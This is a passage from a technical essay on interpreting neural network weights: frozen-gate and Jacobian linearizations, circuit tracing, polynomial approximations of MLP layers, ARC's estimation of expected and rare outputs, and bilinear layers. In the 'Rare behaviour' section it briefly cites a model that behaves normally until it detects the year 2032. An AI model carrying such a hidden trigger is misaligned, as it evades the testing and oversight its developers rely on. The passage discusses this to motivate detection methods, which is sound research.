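Each product UₜVₜ is a fixed linear map, called a transform. The factor φ(eₜ·x − bₜ) determines whether the transform is applied and how strongly, and a penalty during training keeps most transforms inactive on any one input. The formula has the same form as an ordinary gated layer's sum of pieces pᵢqᵢᵀ, but each piece can contain many input and output directions instead of one of each. The best version on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku language model used transforms with 32 to 512 directions.

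The method is meant to fix a weakness of transcoders, which in earlier work split addition into a lookup table with separate features for facts such as "6 + 9 ends in 5". A single linear map might capture the rule behind many such entries. With the same number of active parts, even the smallest mixtures imitated the MLP in the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku more accurately than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation. In a different model, the mixtures also matched the original MLP's responses to small input changes more closely than transcoders did.

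Those comparisons count one transform as one part, even though it can contain hundreds of times as many directions as a transcoder feature, so a description with few active transforms is not necessarily short. Lindsey and colleagues found it about as easy to understand when a transform was active as when a transcoder feature was. One transform was active on full stops, for example, and another on Spanish text. It was harder to understand what the transforms did. They tried listing the pairs of features that each transform connects most strongly, but the lists were difficult to interpret, presumably because of accidental connections like those in the one-layer transformer from the first section. They had more success tracing the computation on specific prompts, though some transforms seemed redundant even there, such as a "France" transform that carried a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature.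 They describe all of this work as preliminary.

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, developed a similar method called a mixture of decoders. It chooses a few linear maps, or experts, for each token out of tens of thousands. For GPT-2 Small, 21,490 separate matrices would need about 51 billion weights. The method avoids this by giving every expert the same matrix D, whose outputs each expert rescales with its own list of factors cₙ. The layer's output is then

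(Σₙ aₙcₙ) ⊙ (Dᵀh)

where aₙ is the weight given to expert n and is zero for most experts, and h is the layer's full vector of hidden units.

In four language models with up to 3 billion parameters, these layers preserved the original model's predictions better than transcoders at every level of sparsity tested. Individual experts also predicted topics such as news categories about as well as transcoder features. But Oldfield and colleagues apply their linear maps to h, which has already passed through GELU or a gated unit like SwiGLU. As the formula shows, the mixture amounts to one dense MLP layer whose outputs are rescaled for each token. That dense layer can compute much of what the original MLP computed, which probably helps explain the mixture's accuracy. The original difficulty remains, because we still have to account for thousands of elementwise gates before we reach the experts.

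## What does linearizing around a single input recover?

Grouping activation regions requires many inputs and still leaves the gates unexplained. A more modest approach describes only what the network does at one chosen input. The gates then have fixed values, so even a network with smooth gates applies a single effective linear map, which we can study with an SVD. But we can replace the network with a linear map in two ways, and they usually give different matrices.

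### The gate and the slope

The frozen-gate linearization treats each gate as a constant. Since a unit's output is g(z)·z, this reproduces the output at the chosen input. The tangent linearization uses the slope of the activation function at z instead. For a whole network this gives the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each input, which predicts the effect of small changes. By the product rule,

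slope = g(z) + z·g′(z)

where g′(z) is the rate at which the gate itself changes. Freezing the gate drops the second term.

For a GELU unit at z = 1, the gate is 0.841 and the slope is 1.083. Multiplying z by the gate gives the correct output of 0.841, while multiplying it by the slope gives 1.083. But if z rises to 1.1, the output rises by 0.109. Multiplying the 0.1 increase in z by the slope gives 0.108, while multiplying it by the gate gives only 0.084.

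| z | Gate | Slope | Output | Slope × z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.159 | −0.083 | −0.159 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 1.083 | 0.841 | 1.083 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 1.012 | 2.996 | 3.036 |

At z = −1, the gate is positive but the slope is negative, so raising z slightly lowers the output. If the gate were frozen, the same change would raise the output.

The gate is also the average slope between 0 and z, because the activation function goes from 0 to act(z) over that interval. So the frozen-gate map accounts for the whole output, measured from zero, while the tangent map describes how the output responds to a small change in the input. We can make the tangent map reproduce the output by adding an offset (−0.242 for the unit at z = 1), but the offset isn't attributed to any input.

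With ReLU, the gate and the slope are equal everywhere except at zero, so the two methods give the same matrix. If the network also has no biases, there is no offset, and the Jacobian times the input equals the output. Arcadia Science (2025) traces this observation to earlier work on the "extended data Jacobian matrix". Researchers have since used it to study image-denoising networks.

### Freezing a whole language model

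James Golden extended the idea to current language models, first in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) and then in a revised version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025). His method relies on the fact that every operation in these models has the form A(x)·x, a matrix that depends on the input times the input itself. He freezes A(x) as follows:

- In RMS normalization, he fixes the number by which the layer divides the vector.
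- In a SwiGLU layer, he fixes the whole factor Swish(Vx) and lets Wx vary. In a GELU unit, he fixes Φ(z).
- In attention, he fixes the attention pattern. The vectors that a head moves between positions are still linear in the layer's input.

The last step is the thought experiment that Elhage and colleagues used for attention-only models. Golden carries it out by marking the frozen terms as constants in the software that calculates derivatives, so the model's own computation stays the same. The software then returns one matrix for each input token, and the model's final vector, from which it computes the next-token scores, is

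y = J₀x₀ + J₁x₁ + … + J_k x_k

where x₀ to x_k are the embedding vectors of the tokens. Every J depends on the entire text, but it multiplies only its own token's vector.

The ordinary Jacobian can't replace these matrices because multiplying it by the input doesn't generally give the output. RMS normalization divides (3, 4) by 3.54 to get about (0.85, 1.13), and freezing the divisor preserves this result. The Jacobian of the same operation, multiplied by (3, 4), gives (0, 0), because making a vector longer doesn't change its normalized version. When a SwiGLU layer's gates are wide open, its output grows with the square of the input, so the Jacobian times the input gives about twice the output. In Golden's tests on whole models, the ordinary Jacobian did not come close to reproducing the final vector.

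The frozen-gate matrices reproduced the model's output almost perfectly in the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families. Golden also applied the method to Phi 4, Ministral and OLMo 2. The largest model was a compressed version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. The relative error was about 10⁻³ with 16-bit numbers and 10⁻⁶ with 32-bit numbers. In the later version, Golden used 64-bit numbers, and the error fell below 10⁻¹³.

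### How much does an exact match prove?

A(x)·x is algebraically equal to the model's output, so the only error comes from rounding and shrinks as the arithmetic gets more precise. A small error therefore confirms that Golden froze the right terms in the software, but it isn't a new finding about language models.

A matrix that maps a single input to the network's output is easy to find. For a nonzero input vector x and an output vector y, the matrix yxᵀ/(x·x) turns x into y. It has rank one and contains no information about the network beyond that input and output. Golden's matrices deserve more attention because they come from the network's actual weights and gates, but we need evidence beyond the matching output that they explain anything about the network.

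The singular vectors of the matrices produced by linearizing around an input are partly interpretable. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". Golden translated the leading output directions into tokens and found plausible continuations such as "most" and "first". Some of the leading input directions corresponded to words in the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin", while others had no clear connection to it. He did the same for the output of each layer. The early layers gave unintelligible results, and recognisable words appeared from about layer 25 in Qwen 3 14B.

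The matrices also have low rank. Golden measures this by the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Over 100 short phrases, the matrix for the first token had an average stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. A stable rank of 1.01 means all the other directions together have 1 percent of the squared gain of the strongest one. Matrices for later tokens had higher stable ranks. Golden concludes that a few singular vectors can approximate the whole computation for a given prompt. This is plausible, but the stable rank measures only gain. A direction with little gain can still supply much of the output if the token's embedding lies mostly along it.

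In another experiment, Golden calculated a matrix for the phrase "The Golden Gate" at an intermediate layer and applied it to the embeddings of unrelated prompts. He then mixed the result into the model's vectors at that layer. Qwen 3 8B continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco". He takes this as evidence that the matrices capture semantic content. It does show that the later layers can turn the matrices' output directions into related text. But a matrix with one dominant output direction pushes almost any input along that direction, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the matrix correctly describes how the model treats other prompts.

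Golden calls the models "pointwise" linear because the map holds only at the input where he calculated it, and can be extremely different a short distance away. In a ReLU network, by contrast, inputs in the same region share a map. For a transformer, each new text needs its own calculation, which took about ten seconds for eight tokens in Llama 3.2 3B and produced about 75 million numbers. A faster approximate method finds only the top singular vectors, and can handle more than 400 tokens if limited to one singular vector per token.

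He also argues that the lack of a valid neighbourhood matters less for language models, since real inputs are sequences of tokens and never lie at arbitrary points between them. This is true, but we still need to know what happens at other inputs. If a model answers "Austin" to a question about Dallas, we want to know what it would answer if the question mentioned Seattle instead. Replacing the word changes the gates and attention patterns, so we can't rely on a map frozen on the Dallas prompt to predict the new answer.

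### Tracing circuits with frozen gates

Frozen gates have a more practical use in circuit tracing, which looks for a small set of units that accounts for a particular behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a method called RelP to score every MLP neuron in Llama 3.1 8B. They freeze the normalization divisors, the attention patterns and the sigmoid inside each SiLU. A "half rule" then splits the credit for the remaining product in each SwiGLU unit equally between its two factors. A neuron's score is its linear effect on the answer in the frozen model, multiplied by the change in its activation between two prompts, or by its activation alone if there is only one prompt.

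The researchers tested this on subject–verb agreement, using pairs of prompts such as "The parents", which should lead to "are", and "The parent", which should lead to "is". They chose the neurons with the highest scores on 300 such pairs, replaced all other neurons' activations with their averages, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb survived on 40 new pairs. They also averaged out the chosen neurons instead, to see whether the preference disappeared. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, and the method counts each one separately at every token position.

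Arora and colleagues ran their final tests on the original model, where the gates could respond to the changes, so their results are better evidence than an exact match. They show that scores from a frozen model can identify neurons that matter in the original model. They don't show whether the size of each score is right.

RelP also did better than integrated gradients, a common method that averages tangent slopes along a path from one activation value to another. For a single GELU unit, averaging the slopes from zero to z gives exactly the gate. In a deep network the two methods differ, because changing one activation also changes many later gates. Integrated gradients accounts for those changes, but it must approximate the average with a limited number of steps. Arora and colleagues used ten steps, each requiring a separate calculation, while RelP needed only one calculation in total.

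A list of neurons doesn't show how they are connected, so the researchers scored the connections between the top 1,000 neurons. The best scoring method blocked all routes through other MLP neurons, so that each score measured a direct effect. A circuit with about 100,000 connections retained more than 80 percent of the model's preference for the correct verb, but that is far too many connections to read. Arora and colleagues also say that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

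Their most readable example is a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. RelP found 257 neurons with high scores. The researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", and then changed the activations of each group. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, and five of the six groups could change the top answer. In most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

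Every part of this analysis requires more than the weights. The frozen gates come from running the model on a prompt, the neuron descriptions come from text that activates the neurons, and the researchers chose the final 23 neurons by hand.

### Why was the gate open?

A frozen map shows which signals passed through the gates, but it treats the gates as given, so it can't explain why a gate was open. That is often what we want to know. For example, if we freeze a head's attention pattern, we can see that the head moved information from "Dallas" to the end of the question, but we can't see why it attended to "Dallas".

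Suppose feature A feeds only the signal of a SwiGLU unit, so that w·x = 2, and feature B feeds only the gate, so that v·x = 3. The unit's output is 2 × Swish(3) = 5.72. The table shows how much of this output each method attributes to each feature.

| Method | Feature A | Feature B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze Swish(v·x), as Golden does | 5.72 | 0 | 5.72 |
| Freeze w·x and the sigmoid | 0 | 5.72 | 5.72 |
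| Half rule, as Arora and colleagues use | 2.86 | 2.86 | 5.72 |
| Tangent | 5.72 | 6.53 | 12.2 |
| Actual loss when the feature is removed | 5.72 | 5.72 | 5.72 for both together |

The three frozen methods all reproduce the output but assign credit for it differently. Golden's map gives feature B no credit, although removing B would shut the unit off. The half rule gives credit to both features and conserves the total credit from layer to layer, which is why Arora and colleagues chose it. But it credits each feature with only half of the output that would be lost by removing it. No split of 5.72 between the features can match the effects of both removals, because the output comes from their interaction and removing either feature eliminates all of it.

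The tangent map includes the movement of the gate, so it detects feature B. But it can't predict what happens when a feature is removed completely. For removing B, it predicts a loss of 6.53, more than the unit's entire output.

ReLU networks have the same problem even though the two linearizations agree. In the AND network from earlier, the map at (1, 1) gives the wrong output if one input changes to 0, because the unit switches off. At (1, 0), the unit is off and the map's coefficients for both inputs are zero, so the map doesn't reveal that changing x₂ to 1 would turn the unit on.

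We can try to explain the gates in the same way as the output. The gate's preactivation v·x is a linear function of the layer's input, and we can trace that input back through earlier layers with another frozen-gate map. The half rule does some of this automatically, since it passes half of the credit back through v·x. But each explanation depends on the gates of earlier layers, which also need explaining, and a language model has thousands of gates per layer. Even a complete set of explanations would cover only why the gates were open on that prompt.

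### Averaging Jacobians over text

If each map is valid for only one prompt, an average over many prompts might describe the model more generally. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, construct such an average, mostly for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They use tangent maps. For a given layer, they calculate how a small change in the residual stream vector h at one token position would change the final layer's vector at the same position and every later one. Then they average over positions and 1,000 prompts that resemble the model's training text:

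J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer

This produces one matrix, J, per layer. Multiplying an internal vector by J and then by the unembedding matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues call this the Jacobian lens, and they interpret the highest-scoring tokens as words that the vector makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

The Jacobian lens averages Jacobians across prompts because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to express a concept with its particular use of that concept in that prompt. The average is meant to capture only the general tendency. An older method, the logit lens, skips the Jacobian and applies the unembedding matrix directly, as if all layers used the same directions. The two methods agree in the last several layers, but the Jacobian lens also gives readable results in earlier ones. In roughly the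 first third of the model, its results are noisy and mostly uninterpretable.

The lens can reveal steps that never appear in the output. When the researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence, the lens showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones. To test whether the lens directions affect what the model does, they also had it think of a sport and then name it. Swapping the lens directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby" changed the answer to "Rugby". Across many categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's top five answers in 88 percent of trials.

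So an average Jacobian can be useful across inputs, at least for showing what a model is ready to say. But it captures only a small part of what happens inside, since combinations of a few lens directions (usually no more than 25) account for at most 10 percent of the variance in the internal vectors. When the researchers suppress this part, the model can still write fluently but struggles with more complex reasoning. The lens can also identify only single-token concepts, so some of what it misses may not be due to averaging.

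Varying the number of prompts or freezing the attention patterns did not change the overall results. But in every version the averages come from running the model on text, so the lens isn't computed from the weights alone. Unlike Golden's maps, it also doesn't reproduce the model's output on any particular prompt.

### What an average can cancel

The absolute-value network has a slope of 1 for positive inputs and −1 for negative inputs. If both are equally common, the average slope is 0, which wrongly suggests that the input has no effect. The weight product gave the same wrong answer earlier. Running the network on more inputs doesn't fix the problem, because it only brings the average closer to 0.

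If 80 percent of the inputs are positive, the average slope is 0.6, which isn't correct for any input. For x = −10, it predicts −6, but the network returns 10. A different mix of positive and negative inputs would give a different average slope for the same network.

Something similar can happen in a SwiGLU unit, whose slope with respect to v·x is proportional to w·x. In the Gemma neuron that Shabalin and Piotrowski plotted, w·x was positive as often as negative when v·x was positive. If its positive and negative values are also about equally large, the average slope with respect to v·x is close to zero. The slope with respect to w·x is Swish(v·x), which is mostly positive there, so it does not average out. The average Jacobian would therefore keep the signal and lose the gate, as freezing does, even though each Jacobian contains both.

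Some of the cancellation in the Jacobian lens's average is intended, because an effect that changes sign with the context is not a general tendency to produce a word. But it is a serious loss for someone who wants to understand the mechanism. Tracking how much the Jacobians vary would at least show that the average leaves something out. In the absolute-value network, the average slope is 0 but the average squared slope is 1, so we would know that the input matters, but not that its sign determines the direction of its effect.

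Averaging also hides rare mechanisms. A unit that opens on one token in a million adds almost nothing to an average over ordinary text, and a sample of 1,000 prompts may not include any token that opens it.

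## Can the gates be averaged without sampling inputs?

The Jacobian lens gets its averages by running a model on a thousand prompts. If we assume a particular distribution for a layer's inputs, we can calculate such an average from the weights instead. The calculation is simplest when the inputs follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, use this assumption to replace whole layers with simpler functions.

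### The average gate

Take a layer of ReLU units and suppose that each input number is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1. A unit's preactivation z = w·x + b is then normal too, with mean b and standard deviation ‖w‖. The average gate is the probability that z is positive:

ḡ = Φ(b/‖w‖)

A unit without a bias is on for half of all inputs. If its bias is −2‖w‖, it is on for 2.3 percent of them.

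Next, we look for the affine map Ax + c that has the smallest average squared error. Each entry of A turns out to be the covariance between one output and one input. To find it, Belrose and Rigg use Stein's lemma, an identity for normal distributions:

Cov(act(z), xⱼ) = wⱼ × (average slope of act at z)

For ReLU, the slope is the gate, so the best matrix is

A = W₂ diag(ḡ₁, ḡ₂, …) W₁

This is the effective linear map with every gate replaced by its average. The offset c makes the average output correct. We can calculate c from each unit's average output, bΦ(b/‖w‖) + ‖w‖φ(b/‖w‖), where φ is the height of the bell curve. For normal inputs with a different mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the formula for A stays the same, but z has mean w·μ + b and variance wᵀΣw.

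For normally distributed inputs, the best linear fit to a layer is its average Jacobian, which uses each unit's average slope. For GELU and SiLU, the average slope differs from the average gate. For example, if z has mean 1 and variance 1, a GELU unit has an average gate of 0.76 and an average slope of 0.87, and the best fit uses 0.87.

In a ReLU layer without biases, every average gate is 1/2, so A is half the weight product. This agrees with the earlier result that half the weight product is the odd part of such a layer. The even part is uncorrelated with the input whenever x and −x are equally likely, so half the weight product is the best linear fit for all such distributions, not only normal ones. The same holds for GELU and SiLU.

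### How much does the fit explain?

If the input z to a ReLU unit is standard normal, the unit's output has a variance of 1/2 − 1/(2π), or 0.341. The best linear fit, z/2 + 0.399, has a variance of 0.25, so it explains 73 percent of the output's variance.

To add a quadratic part, we can use z² − 1, which is uncorrelated with z. (Both are Hermite polynomials, the first two after the constant. When z is standard normal, no two polynomials in this series are correlated, so their contributions to the variance add.) The coefficient of z² − 1 is 0.199 and its variance is 2, so it explains 0.199² × 2 = 0.080, or another 23 percent of the variance. The linear and quadratic parts together explain 97 percent.

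For the absolute value of a standard normal x, a linear fit explains none of the variance, while the quadratic fit, about 0.4 + 0.4x², explains 88 percent. A polynomial of degree two can therefore recover most of a function that the weight product and the average Jacobian both miss.

However, the figure of 97 percent applies to a unit that is on half the time. The same calculation gives much lower figures for units that are rarely on:

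| Function | Inputs that turn it on (%) | Explained by linear part (%) | Explained by linear and quadratic parts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no bias | 50 | 73 | 97 |
| ReLU, b = −1.45‖w‖ | 7.3 | 22 | 61 |
| ReLU, b = −2‖w‖ | 2.3 | 9 | 35 |
| Absolute value | – | 0 | 88 |

The second row uses the average on-rate that Zhu and colleagues measured in Nemotron-H. That model uses ReLU² and its preactivations may not be normally distributed, so the row is only a rough guide. But it suggests that low-degree polynomials work much less well for trained language models than the zero-bias figures imply.

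The percentages for single units also don't apply to layers, because the output weights determine which parts of the units' outputs cancel. The identity and absolute-value networks both consist of two zero-bias ReLU units. The nonlinear parts cancel in the first network and the linear parts cancel in the second, so a linear fit explains all of the first network's variance and none of the second's.

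A fit that is accurate on average can also be wrong at unusual inputs. At z = −5, the quadratic fit to a zero-bias ReLU gives 2.7 instead of 0. This hardly affects the average error, because a standard normal number is below −5 only about three times in ten million.

### Converting an MLP into a polynomial

Belrose and Rigg derive the best polynomial approximation of any chosen degree to a layer with one set of hidden units, including standard MLP layers and gated ones like SwiGLU. The derivation requires averages of products such as act(z)·xⱼ·xₖ, which involve several correlated normal variables. They prove that each of these averages reduces to a combination of averages over z alone. The averages over z have exact formulas for ReLU and GELU, and other activation functions need only a one-dimensional numerical integral.

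The quadratic part also estimates interactions. For the AND network, 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), we can choose normal inputs with the same mean (1/2) and variance (1/4) as inputs of 0 and 1. The calculated average gate is 0.24, close to the true 0.25. The coefficient of x₁x₂ is 0.88, while the true interaction is 1. If we change the bias to 0, the inputs no longer interact, but the coefficient only drops to 0.42, because normal inputs include values that the real ones never take. The quadratic fit does still take the bias into account, unlike the score by Tsang and colleagues.

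Belrose and Rigg tested the method on an image classifier with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained on MNIST. They assumed the inputs came from a mixture of ten normal distributions, one for each digit, with the mean and covariance of that digit's images, rather than from a single normal distribution. Between 500 and about 4,000 training steps, the linear fit became steadily worse, but the quadratic fit stayed nearly as good. They interpret this as a phase in which the network learns to use second-order patterns in the images. At the end of training, quadratic fits still explained over 95 percent of the variance in the network's outputs.

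That variance was measured on artificial images drawn from the mixture, not on real digits. The exact quadratic fit for a mixture needs a matrix with some 95 billion entries, because 784 pixels give about 308,000 linear and quadratic terms. Belrose and Rigg therefore started from the solution for standard normal inputs and improved it by training on samples from the mixture.

In their other experiment, they took the SVD of the linear fit, which has ten input directions, and removed the strongest directions from every real test image. Removing four brought the original network's accuracy below 50 percent, and removing all ten left it no better than chance, although people could still read the digits. The linear fit had therefore found the directions the network relies on in the 784-dimensional input space. A language model would be a harder test, since Sattelberg and colleagues found MNIST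 to be nearly linear.

A polynomial can also have far more parameters than the layer it approximates. For a layer with k inputs and d neurons, a degree-n approximation has d·kⁿ parameters. A GPT-2 Small layer has 768 inputs and 3,072 neurons, so the approximation has 1.8 billion parameters at degree two and 1.4 trillion at degree three, compared with 4.7 million weights in the layer itself. Belrose and Rigg consider degree two the highest feasible for large models. They write that their approach can do little on its own if the best quadratic fit is poor.

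### When the inputs are not normal

Belrose and Rigg defend the normal distribution because it requires the fewest assumptions once the mean and covariance are fixed. They want to learn about the model rather than the quirks of its dataset. The normal distribution is a sensible default, but it poorly describes inputs that contain sparse features.

Suppose a feature is present on 1 percent of inputs, always with a strength of 10, and a unit turns on when the strength exceeds 5. The true average gate is 0.01, but a normal distribution with the same mean and variance gives 4 × 10⁻⁷, more than 20,000 times too small. If we relied on this estimate, we would ignore a unit that detects the feature perfectly.

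A mixture of two narrow bell curves, one for inputs with the feature and one for inputs without it, would fix this case. But each additional independent feature doubles the number of curves, so 20 features need about a million. We would also have to know the features and how often they occur, which we can't get from the weights. Even the mean and covariance usually come from data. So the calculation avoids running the network on samples but still needs information about the inputs.

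### Passing moments through many layers

In a deeper network, the first layer's outputs are not normally distributed, even if its inputs are, because ReLU sets about half of them to exactly zero. Suppose a second-layer unit has the preactivation ReLU(x) − 0.4, where x is standard normal. The unit is on when x exceeds 0.4, which happens 34 percent of the time, but a normal distribution with the same mean and variance would put the figure at 50 percent. The error is smaller when a preactivation adds up many weakly related units, because such sums tend towards a normal distribution, which makes wide networks with random weights the easiest case.

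Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied this case at the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation. They estimate a network's average output for standard normal inputs without running it on any of them. The version called covariance propagation repeats three steps:

1. **Apply the weights.** If the current vector has mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the next preactivations have mean Wμ and covariance WΣWᵀ. This step is exact.
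2. **Average each unit.** Treat the preactivations as normal, and calculate the mean and variance of each unit's output.
3. **Update the covariances.** Multiply the covariance between each pair of different units by both units' average slopes, which for ReLU are their average gates.

The third step keeps only the linear part of each unit's response. This works for pairs of different units because their correlations are small in a wide random network. But it would lose 27 percent of a unit's own variance if the unit's mean preactivation is zero, so the method treats single units separately. When Wu and colleagues removed this separate treatment, along with a related correction, the error no longer shrank as networks became wider.

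More accurate versions also track higher-order cumulants. The first-order cumulants of a distribution are its means, and the second-order ones are its variances and covariances. All the others are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one. To see why they can matter, suppose three numbers are each 1 or −1 with equal probability. They might be independent, or the third might always be the product of the other two. The means and covariances are the same in both cases, so covariance propagation gives the same average output for ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), about 0.11. The true average is 0.125 if the numbers are independent and 0.25 if the third is the product of the others. A third-order cumulant distinguishes the two cases.

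Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed depth and sufficiently small target errors, their best algorithm needs less computation than sampling, by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers random weights and polynomial activation functions. In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient for networks with four. For networks with eight, the fourth-order versions did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the current software is often slower than sampling. Sampling error does not grow with depth, but Wu and colleagues conjecture that their algorithm's squared error grows in proportion to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, n the width and K the highest order tracked.

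The Alignment Research Center acknowledges in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that the methods break down as networks get deeper, and invites others to improve them. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the first phase used networks 256 wide and 32 layers deep. The second uses wider, shallower networks and runs until 17 October 2026.

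In August 2026 a participant published *A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey of the contest's public write-ups compiled with a language model's help. According to the survey, propagating means and variances gave about 40 times the squared error of sampling. Errors in the mean carried over from layer to layer without exploding, so they accumulated over all 32 layers. Higher-order methods did not solve the problem, since the error of the organisers' third-order method grew faster with each doubling of depth and the fourth-order method ran out of memory. Several teams had more success using the calculated averages to improve a sampling method than using them alone. This evidence is informal, and the leading teams had published nothing, but it fits the decline that Wu and colleagues saw at eight layers.

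### Rare behaviour

An average output, like an average Jacobian, can hide behaviour that occurs in only a small part of the input space. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Such behaviour can be too rare for sampling to find but later become common when circumstances change.

One remedy is to average a different quantity, one that equals 1 when the network's output exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Its average is the probability of exceeding the threshold. Wu and colleagues estimated this probability for random networks with four hidden layers, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. That many samples are of little use for estimating probabilities well below 1 in 5,695, but their algorithm had a relative error of under 30 percent for probabilities around two in a million. So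 a calculation from weights can detect behaviour that sampling would almost certainly miss, provided someone has specified what to look for and the assumed distribution is right.

### Trained networks

These results require random weights. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the method starts from a normal distribution and tracks only the simplest departures from it. Training can make specific, more complex departures important, but there are too many to track them all. A layer of 3,072 units has about 29 billion third-order cumulants, counting duplicates. The organisation hopes to give the algorithm "advice" about which departures to track, updated at every step of training, but it has not yet shown how.

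Even a successful algorithm might not give people a readable description. The Alignment Research Center says in *Competing with sampling* that it is not aiming for human understanding. It expects that an explanation of a network may be as long and incomprehensible as the network itself, and intends the explanation for another algorithm to use. This approach drops the third test for a reading, that it should be shorter and clearer than the weights.

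The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* shows how difficult even tiny trained networks are to analyze. Its main examples are ReLU networks that read a sequence of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second largest. The task is to estimate each network's accuracy from its weights. The inputs are standard normal by definition, so any difficulty comes from the networks themselves.

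| Parameters | Numbers in sequence | Accuracy (%) | Best estimate from weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99 | much more efficient than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5 | about as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3 | none that matches sampling |

For the smallest network, the researchers checked the activation regions one by one. For the next, they used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. The largest network has too many regions to check this way. The researchers worked out what several of its 16 hidden units compute, such as the largest number so far, but could not turn this partial understanding into a competitive estimate of the network's accuracy. They say such an estimate would be a major research breakthrough.

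## Does removing the elementwise nonlinearity make weights readable?

The methods so far accept ReLU, GELU or SwiGLU as given and try to work around it. The alternative is to train networks that don't contain it. A bilinear layer is a SwiGLU layer with the Swish removed:

B(x) = W_out · ( (Wx) ⊙ (Vx) )

The layer is still nonlinear because each hidden unit multiplies two weighted sums of the input. But it uses only addition and multiplication, so we can expand the product as in school algebra.

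### From weights to pairwise interactions

Let wᵢ and vᵢ be the two rows of input weights of unit i, and pᵢ its column of output weights. The unit's activation, (wᵢ·x)(vᵢ·x), expands into products xⱼxₖ of two input numbers. Adding up these products over all units gives the coefficient of xⱼxₖ in output number o:

T_ojk = Σᵢ p_oi · w_ij · v_ik

These coefficients form a third-order tensor, which is like a matrix but with three indices instead of two. They depend only on the weights, and they determine the layer's output for every input.

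Usually we want to explain one output direction u, such as the direction that raises a digit classifier's score for "3". Combining the table's slices in the proportions given by u produces an interaction matrix Q, and the output along u is xᵀQx. Since xⱼxₖ equals xₖxⱼ, only the sum of the entries Q_jk and Q_kj matters, so we can replace both with their average. This makes Q symmetric, and a symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors e with real eigenvalues λ. The output is then a sum of weighted squares:

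u·B(x) = λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + …

Each term measures how much of a pattern e the input contains, squares the result, and adds or subtracts it with strength λ. There are no cross terms between the patterns.

Take a single unit with w = (1, 0), v = (0, 1) and output weight 1, which computes x₁x₂. After averaging, Q has 0 on the diagonal and 1/2 in the other two places. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), scaled to length one, with eigenvalues 1/2 and −1/2. This gives

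x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

For the input (5, 1), the two terms are 9 and −4, which sum to 5. For inputs of 0 and 1, the unit computes AND. The two terms cancel at (1, 0), and only the first is left at (1, 1). XOR needs just one eigenvector, because it equals (x₁ − x₂)² for these inputs.

### Input dependence is not the obstacle

If we treat Wx as the signal in a bilinear layer, the entries of Vx are its input-dependent gates, so the earlier argument against weight products applies. For the unit that computes x₁x₂, the product W_out W is (1, 0), which wrongly suggests that the output is x₁. Yet the same weights, combined as T, describe the layer exactly. Input dependence alone therefore doesn't make weights unreadable.

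In a bilinear layer, the gates for an input a + b are the sum of the gates for each part, Va + Vb. In the ReLU network for AND, by contrast, the gate is 0 for each input alone and 1 for both together, so we can't work out the combined gate from the separate ones. Sharkey argues that in a standard MLP the only general way to find the gates is to pass the input through the layer, which makes any explanation based on them circular. We also need an input to compute a bilinear gate's numerical value, but we can divide that value among the parts of the input beforehand, which we can't do for ReLU or GELU.

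The difference is clearest in the interaction between two parts of the input. For a bilinear layer, f(a + b) − f(a) − f(b) + f(0) is always 2aᵀQb. In the ReLU network for AND, inputs of size 0.5, 1 and 2 had interactions of 0, 1 and 3. With x₁x₂, the interactions are 0.25, 1 and 4, the products of the two sizes, so a single coefficient covers every case. The interaction also doesn't depend on the rest of the input, which in the earlier GELU example could reduce an interaction from 0.68 to zero. Sharkey calls bilinear layers "additively pairwise" and standard MLPs "fully nonlinear".

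Ordinary layers are thus hard to read because their nonlinearity has no short algebraic expansion. ReLU has a short formula, max(0, z), but we can't write max(0, a + b + c) as a sum of terms that each depend on only one or two of a, b and c.

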